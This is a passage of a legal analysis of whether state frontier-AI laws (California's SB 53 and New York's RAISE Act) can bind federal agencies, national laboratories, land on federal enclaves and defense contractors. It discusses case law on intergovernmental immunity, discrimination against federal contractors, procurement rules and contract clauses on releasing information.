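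The majority said that Congress need only amend the act if it wanted federal facilities to get permits, and Congress did so in 1977. The amended section covers all substantive and procedural requirements, and it expressly includes permits, recordkeeping and reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for federal facilities lists all three among their duties. Congress used much the same language for water pollution in the Clean Water Act, where the section *Federal facilities pollution control* makes agencies subject to "any recordkeeping or reporting requirement" and to the states' "process and sanctions."

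The 1970 text let the President exempt a federal source of pollution if this was "in the paramount interest of the United States." Each exemption lasted up to a year and was renewable, and the President had to report the exemptions and the reasons for them to Congress every January. The 1977 amendments kept this power and also let the President exempt whole categories of military property, such as weapons and aircraft, by regulation. So even where Congress has most fully subjected federal facilities to state law, it has let the President exempt military equipment.

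Congress has passed no comparable waiver for state AI laws. To bring government-trained models under SB 53, it would have to say clearly that federal agencies must follow state publishing and reporting rules, and it would very probably add a similar exemption for the military.

### Models that agencies train, adapt or run

Suppose the Army trains a frontier model at its own research center in California, and the state demands a published framework, a transparency report and notice of critical safety incidents. The state's best argument would be that SB 53 is like the traffic rule in *Johnson* about turning at street corners. SB 53 applies to everyone who trains a large enough model, it does not require developers to get permission to train one, and writing a report affects the Army's work only incidentally.

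This would probably fail. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an Ohio uranium plant, one side argued that *Hancock* covered only state rules that could shut a federal facility down. The Court saw no important difference between requiring a permit and ordering compliance with the state's rules, since either way the state was claiming the power to dictate how the facility did federal work. SB 53's framework duty would also dictate how the Army did federal work, by requiring it to set up internal governance, decide how to treat dangerous capabilities, and then follow the framework it had written.

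The duty to report incidents is less intrusive because it leaves the Army free to train and use the model as it likes. It is the part of SB 53 most like a traffic rule. But Florida's inspection fee was also a small burden, and Congress mentioned reporting expressly when it widened the pollution waivers, which suggests that it did not think general wording was enough. Without a waiver, the Army could still share information voluntarily, as the federal facilities in Kentucky did, but California could not penalize it for declining.

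Often an agency will instead start with a company's model. If Air Force engineers fine-tune it on a government network, any new duties that result would fall on the Air Force as the developer, and the Air Force is immune. The engineers themselves have no duties under either act. *Johnson* would bar a state from fining them personally for doing the work without its approval, just as it barred Maryland from fining the mail driver. This immunity covers only their official duties, so it would not protect an engineer who used the model to commit fraud.

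The company still has its duties for the model it originally trained. It trained that model for its own business, and regulating the company is different from regulating its customer. California can require the company to report what it knows about an incident on the Air Force's network, but it cannot require the Air Force to give the company any information.

The question is harder if the company has promised in its framework to monitor every deployment for misuse and the Air Force refuses to be monitored. A penalty would punish the company for breaking its own commitment, and the Air Force would remain free to refuse. That is probably still regulation of the company, because it could have written the framework differently. If a state instead required developers to monitor every customer, the state would be setting the terms on which the Air Force could use the software, and the federal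 government would have a much stronger objection.

### National laboratories that private firms operate

The Energy Department owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, and Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which does mostly civilian science. A separate limited liability company runs each lab under contract. Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, is a partnership that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel. Brookhaven Science Associates, LLC, is a partnership between Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, and the State University of New York's research foundation, on behalf of Stony Brook University.

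One of these firms might train a frontier model for the department on the laboratory's own computers. If the firm, and not the department, did the training, it would probably be a frontier developer. As a limited liability company, it would be a "person" under New York's act and almost certainly under California's. New York's exemption for academic research would not cover it, because a company that a university partly owns is not a college.

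Whether either firm would be a *large* frontier developer depends on what counts as gross revenue, which neither act defines. Both laboratories have budgets of more than $500 million a year, nearly all of it federal money for salaries, equipment and other costs. If that money counts as the operator's revenue, both firms exceed the threshold, but if only the fee for managing the laboratory counts, neither would come close on its own. Affiliates' revenue also counts, and Battelle's is in the billions. But an affiliate must control the firm, be controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it, and it isn't clear that one of two partners in a joint company controls it.

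Because of the Constitution, these questions probably don't matter in practice. *Goodyear* concerned a mechanic named Esto Miller, who fell from a scaffold at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which the Energy Department owned and the Goodyear Atomic Corporation operated. His glove had apparently caught on a protruding bolt, a hazard that Ohio's safety rules prohibited. Miller received about $9,000 in workers' compensation. Ohio's constitution entitled him to another 15 to 50 percent, or roughly $1,350 to $4,500, if his employer had broken a specific state safety rule, and the state would recover the money by raising Goodyear's premiums.

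The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not directly regulate federal work at a government-owned site without clear permission from Congress, even if a private contractor runs the site. It pointed out that a contractor had also run the Paducah plant, one of the facilities in *Hancock*. Miller still won because a 1936 federal statute let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal property just as they would to private property. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the extra award would otherwise have been direct regulation.

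In a survey that is more encouraging for states, Rubenstein correctly writes that contractors rarely become arms of the federal government merely by performing a federal contract. But a firm that operates a government-owned laboratory is not a typical contractor. The decision in *Goodyear* depended on who owned the facility and whose function it performed. The federal government owns Livermore, and the laboratory performs a federal function.

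California has already lost a case of this kind. The Santa Susana Field Laboratory, northwest of Los Angeles, was a rocket and nuclear research site where a reactor partly melted down in 1959. The Energy Department accepted responsibility for the radioactive contamination, set the cleanup standard and hired Boeing, which owned most of the land, to do the cleanup. In 2007 California passed a law requiring the site to be clean enough for subsistence farming. By one undisputed estimate, cleaning the groundwater to that level could take 50,000 years.

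In *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held the law invalid. It reasoned that the state had replaced the department's standard with its own and so had regulated the department's cleanup, even though Boeing was doing the work. The court distinguished general taxes, which might cost a contractor money but did not control how it did its work. It also found the law discriminatory because it named this one site.

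SB 53 is milder than that law because it lets each developer choose its own safety measures. The laboratory's operator could argue that it still has to follow those measures under threat of a state penalty, while the department may want to change them without asking anyone. The state could answer that publishing a report does not change how the laboratory trains a model. If so, the reporting duties might survive even if the duty to comply with a framework did not. *Goodyear* leaves a little room for this argument, because the Court did not say how direct a regulation must be. But probably neither state can enforce its act against a laboratory's operator over a model it trains on federal computers for the Energy Department.

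New York's law has an additional problem at Brookhaven, a federal laboratory. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. At Brookhaven, this would impose both a condition on operating, which the Court rejected in *Hancock*, and a fee, which it rejected in *Mayo*.

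State AI law would need a waiver like the one in the workers' compensation statute to reach the laboratories, and *United States v. Washington* shows the limits of such a waiver. The case concerned the Hanford site in Washington State, where the federal government once produced nuclear weapons and private contractors now do most of the cleanup. In 2018 the state made it easier for federal contract workers there to get compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain diseases. No one else at the site got this benefit, and the federal government paid the claims. The United States said that between $17 million and $37 million in claims was at stake.

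The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the law invalid because the federal waiver let Washington extend its general compensation laws to federal sites but did not clearly let it write a special law for them. The Court was concerned that voters would have no reason to restrain a state that gave its residents benefits at the federal government's expense. By then Washington had replaced the 2018 provision with one covering workers at any radioactive waste facility. Under the same reasoning, even if Congress passed a waiver allowing state AI reporting rules at federal laboratories, a court would expect those rules to be the same ones private developers follow.

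The operating firms do not have this immunity in their own right. If Battelle trained a frontier model on its own computers for commercial sale, its work for the Energy Department elsewhere would not exempt it from either act. A company that supplies a model to a laboratory also keeps its duties as the model's developer.

### Federal enclaves

Most state law also does not apply on some federal land, known as federal enclaves. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress exclusive legislative power over places that the federal government buys, with the state legislature's consent, for "Forts, Magazines, Arsenals, dock-Yards, and other needful Buildings."

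Federal land becomes an enclave only if the state consented to the purchase, ceded jurisdiction separately, or entered the Union on terms that left jurisdiction with the United States. The state may also have kept some powers, such as the power to tax. Since 1940, a federal agency has had to accept jurisdiction formally, and if it hasn't, the law presumes that no jurisdiction was transferred. Large bases often consist of parcels acquired at different times, so a state law can apply at one building but not at another.

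State laws already in force when the transfer takes place normally continue as federal law until Congress changes them. In *James Stewart & Co. v. Sadrakula* (1940), for instance, the Supreme Court held that a New York safety rule about planking on construction sites still applied where a contractor was building a post office, because it was older than the transfer. Laws that the state passes later generally don't apply, with three main exceptions:

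- The state reserved the power to make them when it gave up jurisdiction.
- Congress has let them in, as it did for workers' compensation in 1936.
- They merely update a regulatory scheme that already existed at the time of transfer.

SB 53 dates from 2025, so it would need one of these exceptions to apply on land that became an enclave before then. The third does not help, because California had no earlier scheme for regulating frontier AI for SB 53 to update. Congress has not allowed state AI laws to apply in enclaves either. A federal statute adopts current state *criminal* law for enclaves, but SB 53 relies on civil penalties. The same reasoning applies to the RAISE Act. Both acts would probably continue to apply as existing law on land that becomes an enclave after they take effect.

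Enclave status makes little difference for a laboratory training a model for the Energy Department. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Goodyear* that the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, though on federal land, was not in an enclave, and the shield against direct state regulation still covered it. Enclave status matters more for private companies that use federal land for their own business.

### Data centers on federal land

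The federal government has been trying to attract such companies. In July 2025, after an executive order on data centers, the Energy Department chose four of its sites where private developers could build AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Paducah, where the plant that Kentucky tried to regulate in *Hancock* stood. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on unused land at five bases, one of which, Edwards, is in California.

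A company that leases such land to train commercial models is not performing a federal function, so *Goodyear* would not protect it. It might still be protected if the land is an enclave. In *Humble Pipe Line Co. v. Waggonner* (1964), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not tax oil and gas companies' property on an Air Force base where they held leases. The United States had exclusive jurisdiction over the base and did not lose it by leasing land for private commercial use. The operator of a data center at Edwards could make the same argument if its parcel is an enclave and California kept no relevant power over it. The operator would need to check the deeds and the records of cession and acceptance. Some state rules may apply on federal land anyway. Rubenstein gives environmental permitting as an example, depending on the arrangements among the federal government, the state and the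 private parties.

Even then, the company would gain less than it might hope, because an enclave limits state power over what happens on the land, and many of SB 53's duties concern what a company publishes or files from its headquarters. If a San Francisco developer trained its next public model at a data center on a California enclave, the likely results would be as follows:

| Duty | Where the company performs it | Likely effect of the enclave |
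|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and transparency reports | At headquarters and on its website | None |
| Send incident reports and risk summaries to the state | At headquarters | None, though the company may object to reporting events on the enclave |
| Follow the framework when securing model weights | Partly at the data center | The state may be unable to penalize a lapse at the site |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Mainly where the employee works | Staff based at the data center may lose the protection |

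The objection about reporting has some support in *Pacific Coast Dairy v. Department of Agriculture* (1943). California had tried to use a dairy's state license to punish it for selling milk below the state's minimum price at Moffett Field, a military enclave. The Supreme Court held that the state could not do this, even though the dairy needed the license for its business elsewhere in California. A developer could argue that a penalty for failing to report an accident at its data center on an enclave would likewise regulate the enclave from outside. This argument seems weaker than the dairy's, because the dairy was punished for sales made on the enclave, while the developer would be punished for not filing a report from its office in San Francisco.

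The enclave question hardly arises for the four Energy Department sites, because none is in California or New York, so neither state could regulate the land anyway. A San Francisco company that trains a model at Paducah still has to publish its framework and transparency report under SB 53. New York's act covers the same model as soon as the company deploys it in New York, even if all the computing took place in Kentucky.

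## Does the law unlawfully regulate or single out federal contractors?

Most defense AI comes from private companies that train models on their own or rented computers. The ban on direct regulation protects such a company only if it counts as part of the government, or if the state is controlling the government through it. A state also may not discriminate against federal contractors by treating them worse than comparable parties because of whom they work for. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably satisfy both rules for most defense work. The harder cases are models that only the government buys and New York's exemption for its own research consortium.

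### Why a contractor is not the government

For about a century after *McCulloch*, the Supreme Court broadly protected people who dealt with the federal government. In 1842 it struck down a county tax on a federal officer, and in 1928 it struck down a state tax on gasoline that a dealer sold to the Coast Guard. It reasoned that such taxes interfered with the means Congress had chosen to carry out federal powers.

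The retreat began with *James v. Dravo Contracting Co.* (1937), which let West Virginia tax a firm building locks and dams for the United States. In *Penn Dairies* (1943), the Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy that supplied an Army camp, even though the Army would pay more as a result. The Court said firms do not perform governmental functions merely by contracting to supply the government.

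*United States v. New Mexico* (1982) involved three contractors with much closer ties to the government than a dairy. They managed, maintained or built federal nuclear facilities in the state. The Energy Department advanced them the money for their work and owned what they bought with it. The United States argued that New Mexico could not tax them because they were agents of the federal government, but the Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a contractor shares the government's tax immunity only if the two are so closely connected that they "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities," and these firms were separate businesses working for profit.

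That ruling concerned taxes, which do not regulate how a laboratory does its work. It is therefore consistent with *Goodyear*, which bars a state from directly regulating work at a federal site. But under the ruling, an ordinary AI supplier is very unlikely to count as the government, because it has its own investors and management and usually many other customers.

*South Carolina v. Baker* (1988) concerned states' immunity from federal taxes, the reverse of federal immunity from state law. Congress had removed the federal tax exemption for interest on unregistered state bonds, and South Carolina objected that this taxed the state. The Court upheld the change, 7–1. It held that a tax on people who deal with a government is not a tax on that government, even if it raises the government's costs, and said that later cases had "thoroughly repudiated" the older theory that it was.

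The Supreme Court said in a footnote in *New Mexico* that state taxes on contractors are still invalid if they "substantially interfere" with federal activities. Judges disagree about whether this is a separate limit on neutral state laws or whether such interference is a matter for Congress.

### The liquor reports in North Dakota

The U.S. Supreme Court divided over that question in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a case about a reporting duty on military suppliers. Two Air Force bases were buying liquor directly from out-of-state distillers to save money. North Dakota required anyone who brought liquor into the state to report the volume each month. In 1986 it also began requiring out-of-state suppliers that sold directly to a base to label each bottle as meant only for use there. Five suppliers then refused to ship to the bases, and a sixth raised its prices by $0.85 to $20.50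 a case.

The justices upheld the reporting rule unanimously and the labeling rule 5–4, but they did not agree on a test.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that a state law is invalid only if it directly regulates the federal government or discriminates against it or anyone it deals with. Any further protection has to come from Congress. The state's two liquor rules applied to suppliers, so neither regulated the Air Force. To decide whether they discriminated, Stevens looked at the state's whole liquor system. Other retailers had to buy from licensed wholesalers in the state, while the military could also buy from out-of-state suppliers, so the system favored the military.

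Justice William Brennan, also writing for four justices, thought a neutral law is also invalid if it "actually and substantially interferes with specific federal programs." He would have struck down the labeling rule, which applied only to sales to federal bases and had driven suppliers away. He considered the reporting rule lawful because it applied to everyone importing liquor, and there was no evidence that it had interfered with the military's purchasing since it began in 1978.

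Justice Antonin Scalia cast the deciding vote to uphold the labels. He thought they did not discriminate, because the military could avoid them by buying from wholesalers in the state, as every other retailer had to. He did not say whether a neutral law could be invalid because of its burden alone. *State Regulation of Federal Contractors* (Rubenstein, 2020) therefore describes the Court as split 4–4 on that question and argues for Stevens's answer.

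Suppose that Google had to tell California about a critical safety incident involving a model it supplies to the Air Force. Each opinion would treat the duty a little differently:

- Under Stevens's opinion, the duty is valid because it falls on Google and applies equally to incidents involving civilian customers. Its cost to the Air Force does not matter unless Congress has acted.
- Under Scalia's, there is no discrimination for the same reason. His opinion leaves open any argument based purely on the burden.
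- Under Brennan's, Google could try to prove that the duty seriously disrupts a federal program, for example by driving suppliers away. That would be difficult at the moment, since the Pentagon announced eight suppliers for its classified networks four months after SB 53 took effect.

*North Dakota* is an imperfect comparison because the Twenty-first Amendment gives states a special power over liquor that they don't have over AI. Stevens also wrote that courts should defer to commanders on military operations, though not on "civilian commercial issues" such as buying liquor. A report on the amount of liquor entering a state reveals much less about operations than a report on how a model failed on a classified network. The case is therefore good authority that a state may require reports from military suppliers, but it gives weaker support for what a state may require those reports to contain.

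### How courts test for discrimination

The discrimination test comes mainly from two cases about pensions. In *Davis v. Michigan Department of Treasury* (1989), Michigan taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of retired state and local employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the state, 8–1. Michigan said the exemption helped it hire and keep good employees, but the Court called that interest "simply irrelevant."

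In *Dawson v. Steager* (2019), West Virginia had fully exempted the pensions of some retired state and local police officers and firefighters from state income tax, but not the pension of James Dawson, a retired US marshal whose work had been much like that of the exempted officers. The Court ruled unanimously for Dawson. It didn't matter that only a few state retirees received the benefit or that the legislature meant to help them rather than hurt federal retirees.

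Both cases applied a federal statute on taxing federal pay, but the Court treats the statute's test as the same as the constitutional one. A court first identifies whom the state treats better, then asks whether the federal party is in a similar position, judged by how the state defined the favored group. If so, the law is invalid unless a significant difference between the two explains the different treatment. The state's motive is not part of the test. *United States v. Washington* was easier because the compensation law there expressly applied only to people doing federal work.

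### Two bans and a minimum wage

Three recent appeals court rulings about immigration detention show how these rules work for contractors.

In 2019, California passed AB 32, which banned the operation of private detention facilities in the state, with some exceptions. In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Newsom* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California noted that private facilities provided about 96 percent of the detention space that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used in California. The court blocked the law only in part. In 2022, a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 8–3 that GEO, a private prison company, and the United States were likely to win. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that California could not control federal detention by overriding ICE's decision to use contractors. Chief Judge Mary Murguia dissented, arguing that the law regulated private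 companies and left the federal government free to run its own facilities.

New Jersey's 2021 law was narrower and banned new or renewed contracts for immigration detention. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit struck it down as applied to CoreCivic, 2–1, in *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025). CoreCivic ran the only private immigration detention center in the state, and ICE said that without it, officers would have to drive detainees more than 250 miles to Pennsylvania.

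Judge Stephanos Bibas, writing for the majority, accepted that the law's wording did not cover the federal government. But he reasoned that only the federal government buys immigration detention, so banning anyone from selling it had the same effect as banning the government from buying it. He also relied on the footnote in *New Mexico* and found that the law substantially interfered with a core federal function. He noted that New Jersey's lawyer had conceded that the state's theory would let all 50 states forbid contractors to build weapons for the military. Bibas limited the holding to bans in markets where the government is the only available buyer and the service carries out a core federal power. He did not decide whether states may impose neutral conditions on contracts.

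Judge Thomas Ambro's dissent followed Stevens. He wrote that a neutral law that applies only to private companies is an indirect regulation, however much it affects the government. He also doubted that judges could separate a burden from a ban. If New Jersey taxed contractors for each detainee, judges would have to decide at what rate the tax became a ban. Ambro thought the argument that the government was the only buyer was really about discrimination, and that it failed because no one had shown that the state treated a comparable party better. New Jersey also banned private companies from running ordinary prisons for its own convicts.

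Rubenstein criticizes both rulings for expanding immunity when Congress could have overridden the state laws. He objects especially that the Third Circuit examined New Jersey's motive, which *Davis* and *Dawson* had treated as irrelevant. He is right about those two cases, but the majority's argument about a market with one buyer does not depend on motive. Ambro's objection is harder to answer, because the majority gave no measure of how much interference is too much. The majority's weapons example shows the opposite risk, that a state could cut off a military supplier until Congress acted. However, Congress could override such a state law in the defense authorization act it passes every year.

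The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Nwauzor v. GEO Group* (2025). GEO paid immigration detainees in Tacoma, Washington, $1 a day for work such as cooking and cleaning. Detainees and the state sued under Washington's minimum wage law and won a total of $23.2 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Seek Government View in GEO Detainee $1-a-Day Pay Case* (2026). The court upheld the award 2–1, distinguishing *Newsom* because a wage law raises the cost of detention without taking away the government's choice of contractor.

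GEO argued that Washington discriminated against it by requiring it to pay the minimum wage when the state does not pay that wage to people in its own facilities. The majority compared GEO with other private companies, which all had to pay the minimum wage. Judge Mark Bennett, in dissent, thought the court should have compared GEO with state-run facilities.

GEO has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. GEO Group (2026) argues in its reply brief that only the Ninth Circuit gives contractors performing distinctly federal functions "substantially narrower" protection than the government. State of Washington (2026) argues that its wage law has never applied to the federal government and has always applied to private companies. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25-828* (2026), the justices asked for the federal government's views in May, the government filed its brief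 on September 15, and Washington responded two weeks later. A ruling for GEO on the merits could weaken the best recent precedent for applying SB 53 to defense contractors.

The Supreme Court has already decided another GEO case, in which the contractor argued that it had followed the government's directions. *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the justices unanimously called this argument a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. They did not decide which state laws may apply to contractors.

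### Are frontier developers singled out?

Appeals in federal court challenges to SB 53 would go to the Ninth Circuit, where *Newsom* and *Nwauzor* are binding. Appeals in federal court challenges to the RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit. *CoreCivic* binds neither court, though both could find it persuasive.

The states have a good case under either approach. The thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, and a company that has never sold anything to the government has the same duties as one that sells to the Pentagon. A company that violates those duties may have to pay a penalty, but its customer can still buy the model. These laws are much closer to a minimum wage law than to a ban on detention contracts.

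The contractors' best reply is that only a few companies exceed both thresholds, and many of them are military suppliers. Courts trust general taxes partly because the state's own voters also pay them and will object if they rise too much. In *North Dakota*, Brennan worried that no one in the state legislature would speak for out-of-state distillers or the Air Force. Legislators could likewise add duties for a few AI companies without ordinary voters noticing, and the companies could pass some of the cost on to the federal government.

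This argument probably fails, because the small number of companies covered does not show that comparable companies get better treatment. The companies with lighter duties have less revenue or smaller models, and they include defense start-ups. The largest developers also have a political voice. Business groups lobbied on SB 53, and California's legislature narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

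California's act also favors federal contractors in one respect. Under its contract-conflict clause, a federal contract can displace a duty, but a contract with a bank or hospital cannot. This counts against a claim of discrimination under Stevens's approach, which looks at the whole system. New York's act has no such clause, so it treats federal and private contracts alike, which is not discrimination.

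Motive could matter if a court followed the Third Circuit. A company might then quote Governor Newsom's remark about national security in his SB 1047 veto message. The remark would be weak evidence of hostility to the military, and it would be irrelevant under *Davis* and *Dawson*.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they operate in the state, and this rule is more open to legal challenge. In *United States v. Town of Windsor* (1985), the Second Circuit said that enforcing the substance of a permit requirement against federal contractors would have the same effect as enforcing it against the government. A supplier could argue that New York's filing rule is in effect a permit requirement.

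The state could answer that the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The text that the New York State Senate published does not require officials to find that a developer is competent or its model safe before the developer may operate. That makes the rule easier to defend than a license, though the company must still file and pay first. Federal procurement rules could strengthen the objection to the rule, as they did in *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas*.

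### New York's exemption for Empire AI

The RAISE Act fully exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that share computing power, much of it paid for by the state. It exempts accredited colleges only "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research. Empire AI would still be exempt if it trained a frontier model and licensed it to businesses, but a company that bought the model and developed it further might not be.

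A contractor could argue that New York has exempted its own project, Empire AI, from rules that apply to federal ones. Arguing that only one consortium benefits, or that legislators only wanted to support research, would not help the state, since *Dawson* rejected similar arguments. The result would depend on which developers are in a similar position to Empire AI.

A company such as OpenAI would have trouble showing that it is comparable to Empire AI. OpenAI sells models to the public for profit, while the consortium exists to give researchers computing power. That difference is significant even if the exemption's wording does not depend on it. But a nonprofit institute in New York, outside any college, might train an open scientific model under a contract with a federal agency. It would do much the same work as Empire AI, with federal instead of state money, and would have to publish transparency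 reports that Empire AI does not have to publish.

The institute would still have to persuade the court to compare it with a state-backed body. The majority in *Nwauzor* compared a private contractor only with other private companies, an approach that would favor New York. The Second Circuit does not have to follow that ruling, and the institute could cite *Phillips Chemical Co. v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960). There, the Supreme Court struck down a Texas tax because it treated companies leasing federal land worse than companies leasing state land, which is close to the comparison the institute would need.

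Even if the institute won, the effect on the act would probably be small. A court could extend the exemption to comparable federal research and leave the rest of the act in force. Or the legislature could replace the named exemption with one for all nonprofit research, whoever funds it. Neither change would exempt the Pentagon's main commercial suppliers.

### When the government is the only buyer

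A contractor has a better argument if the model is contract-only, because only the agency will receive the model. But the company still does not become part of the government. The firms in *New Mexico* worked for the government with federal money and remained separate businesses.

The company could instead rely on the reasoning in *CoreCivic*, since the federal government is the only buyer and national defense is clearly a core federal power. But there is no ban here, and *CoreCivic* expressly left neutral conditions open. The company might answer that a duty on this particular model affects only a federal purchase, whatever the act does elsewhere.

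Ambro's dissent shows the problem with that answer. The market covered by almost any general law can be divided until one segment contains only the federal government. A minimum wage applies to guards at an immigration detention center, but that does not make it a law about immigration detention. A court would more likely use the category in the statutes, which is frontier models. A bank could also commission a model for its sole use, and the developer would have the same duties.

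The duty to follow its own framework could interfere with an agency's project more than the duty to report incidents, because only the first could change what the company builds. For example, a framework might promise that every model will refuse to help design dangerous pathogens, while an agency working on vaccines orders a model without that restriction, to be used only under its contract. A penalty for building that model would resemble the cleanup law in *Boeing*, which controlled how a contractor did its federal work.

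In California, the contract-conflict clause would probably suspend that duty, but in New York the company would need a federal defense. The state could respond that it never chose the restriction and that the company could have written an exception for such work into its framework. That is a good response if the company can publish the exception, redacted if necessary, but a weaker one if even a redacted exception would reveal a secret program. In that case, though, the company might do better to rely on secrecy law than on immunity.

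Either state could lose much of this protection by writing special rules for military models. In *United States v. King County* (2024), the Ninth Circuit struck down a county's attempt to stop deportation flights from its airport because it both regulated the federal government directly and discriminated against it. A requirement that developers get state approval before supplying a model to the armed forces would be open to challenge on the same two grounds. An extra reporting requirement for military sales alone would be too, although a court might find only discrimination.

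## Do contract terms, procurement rules, secrecy law or defense orders displace a duty?

Even if a company cannot claim the government's immunity, a specific federal rule or document may still excuse it from a state duty. Four kinds matter most for defense work: the rules for choosing contractors, the terms of the contract, the law on classified information, and orders under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President put defense orders ahead of civilian ones. They are most important in New York, because its act has no clause covering conflicts with contract terms.

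### Procurement rules and New York's filing requirement

Section 1428 of the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, is the provision that procurement rules are most likely to displace. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956). In 1954 the United States hired Leslie Miller, a construction firm, to build facilities at an Air Force base in Arkansas. The firm had no state contractor's license, and Arkansas prosecuted and fined it for bidding, signing the contract and starting work without one.

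The Court reversed the conviction in an unsigned opinion. Congress had told the armed forces to choose a "responsible" bidder, and defense regulations defined this by a firm's finances, experience, organization and past performance. Arkansas's licensing board judged applicants on almost the same points. Requiring a license therefore gave the board "a virtual power of review" over the federal decision that a bidder was responsible. The Court also relied on *Johnson v. Maryland*, the mail truck case.

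Section 1428 resembles a license in that a large developer must file and pay before it operates in the state. But in the text that the New York State Senate published, the filing is a registration, and officials do not assess the company's competence or the safety of its models. The company gives its names, its addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more.

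New York's requirement is best described as registration with a fee. The main reasoning of *Leslie Miller* does not fit it, because New York asks only for the supplier's owners and contact details and leaves the Pentagon to decide whether the supplier can do the work.

New York could lose this advantage through its own rules. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office," so officials could add questions about finances, technical ability or safety record. If they then refused statements from companies with poor answers, the filing would become much like Arkansas's license.

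Several lower courts have also read *Leslie Miller* broadly. In *Gartrell Construction v. Aubry* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that California could not penalize a federal contractor for building without a state license. In *United States v. Virginia* (1998), the Fourth Circuit held that private investigators who did background checks for the FBI were exempt from state licensing and registration. Two trial courts later applied the same reasoning to companies that collect federal student loans. The Virginia case is the most useful to an AI company because it involved registration, although that registration was part of a system for licensing investigators.

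Rubenstein argued in 2020 that these courts had turned a narrow ruling into a general ban. In 1954 the military had to take the lowest responsible bid, so the check on whether a bidder was responsible often decided who won. Since 1984 agencies have usually weighed quality against price, and the check is often a formality. Federal rules also require construction contractors to obtain any state licenses they need. In *North Dakota*, the liquor case, the four justices who joined the lead opinion also found that a statute requiring the military to buy from the most competitive source did not displace the state's reporting and labeling rules, even if those rules raised prices.

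Rubenstein's reading seems right for a filing that does not require a company to pass any test. *Leslie Miller* may also apply less strongly to prototype deals. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award, for example, was an "other transaction," a type of agreement that most procurement statutes and regulations do not govern. A company with such an agreement would have trouble showing that New York had interfered with a responsibility check that the Pentagon did not have to make.

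The answer matters little for the main suppliers. The statement covers the developer as a whole, so a company that offers any civilian frontier model in New York must file one even if its military models are exempt. The exemption would at most reduce its fee, and even that is uncertain, because the act divides the regulator's costs in "pro rata shares" but does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else.

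The objection is stronger for a developer whose only work in New York is federal, because the filing and the fee are then conditions on federal work alone. A court might well excuse them. A developer that loses the argument risks $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. The attorney general could also argue that a missing statement is a failure to transmit a required document, which carries the act's much larger civil penalties.

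### Contract terms on releasing information

The other disclosure duties are more likely to conflict with the contract itself. The Pentagon's additions to the government-wide purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), include a standard clause on releasing information, 252.204-7000. Under it, a contractor "shall not release to anyone outside the Contractor's organization any unclassified information" about the contract or a related program. The clause exempts information that the contracting officer has cleared in writing, that is already public, or that comes from work the officer has designated as fundamental research.

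The clause covers confidential incident reports and risk summaries sent to a state office, as well as documents posted on a website, because the office is outside the contractor's organization.

The notice period also leaves little or no time to meet the state deadlines. The contractor must ask for approval at least 10 business days before the planned release. If it asks on the day it discovers an incident, that period normally ends on the 14th day, one day before California's deadline and long after New York's 72 hours have run out. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer.

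In California, the duty would probably lapse only if the company had asked and the officer had refused or not answered in time.

In New York, the company would have to argue that the clause preempts the state duty because the Pentagon adopted it by regulation. It could rely on *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the generic drug case, since it cannot lawfully report without federal permission. The state could answer that the clause is meant to keep sensitive material from the public, not from a regulator that must protect it, and that the officer can grant permission. The company has the better argument if the officer has refused, but a much weaker one if it never asked.

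A 2020 ruling by a federal trial court in Connecticut helps the AI company. As Rubenstein recounts, the state's banking commissioner demanded records from a student loan servicer, and the court held that the federal Privacy Act, agency regulations and the servicer's contract all barred the demand. The AI company's case would be harder if the information was unclassified, because it could not rely on a statute like the Privacy Act.

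The DFARS clause covers only information about the contract, so it does not excuse a contractor from reporting a failure at a hospital that uses the same model. The Pentagon includes the clause only when the contractor will handle unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release, and an other transaction contains it only if the parties agree.

Suppliers must impose a similar restriction on their subcontractors. Anthropic supplied its government models through partners' platforms. A developer in that position could owe its partner a duty of secrecy but be unable to use section 5(d), which does not cover contracts between companies.

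Some contract terms favor the states. The federal government's standard terms for buying commercial products have long required the seller to obey the state laws that apply to its performance of the contract. Rubenstein doubts federal officials' argument that contracts can displace state law but cannot preserve it. A contract that requires a company to obey state law is weak evidence, at best, of a strict conflict with SB 53.

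### What the Anthropic dispute shows about who sets the terms

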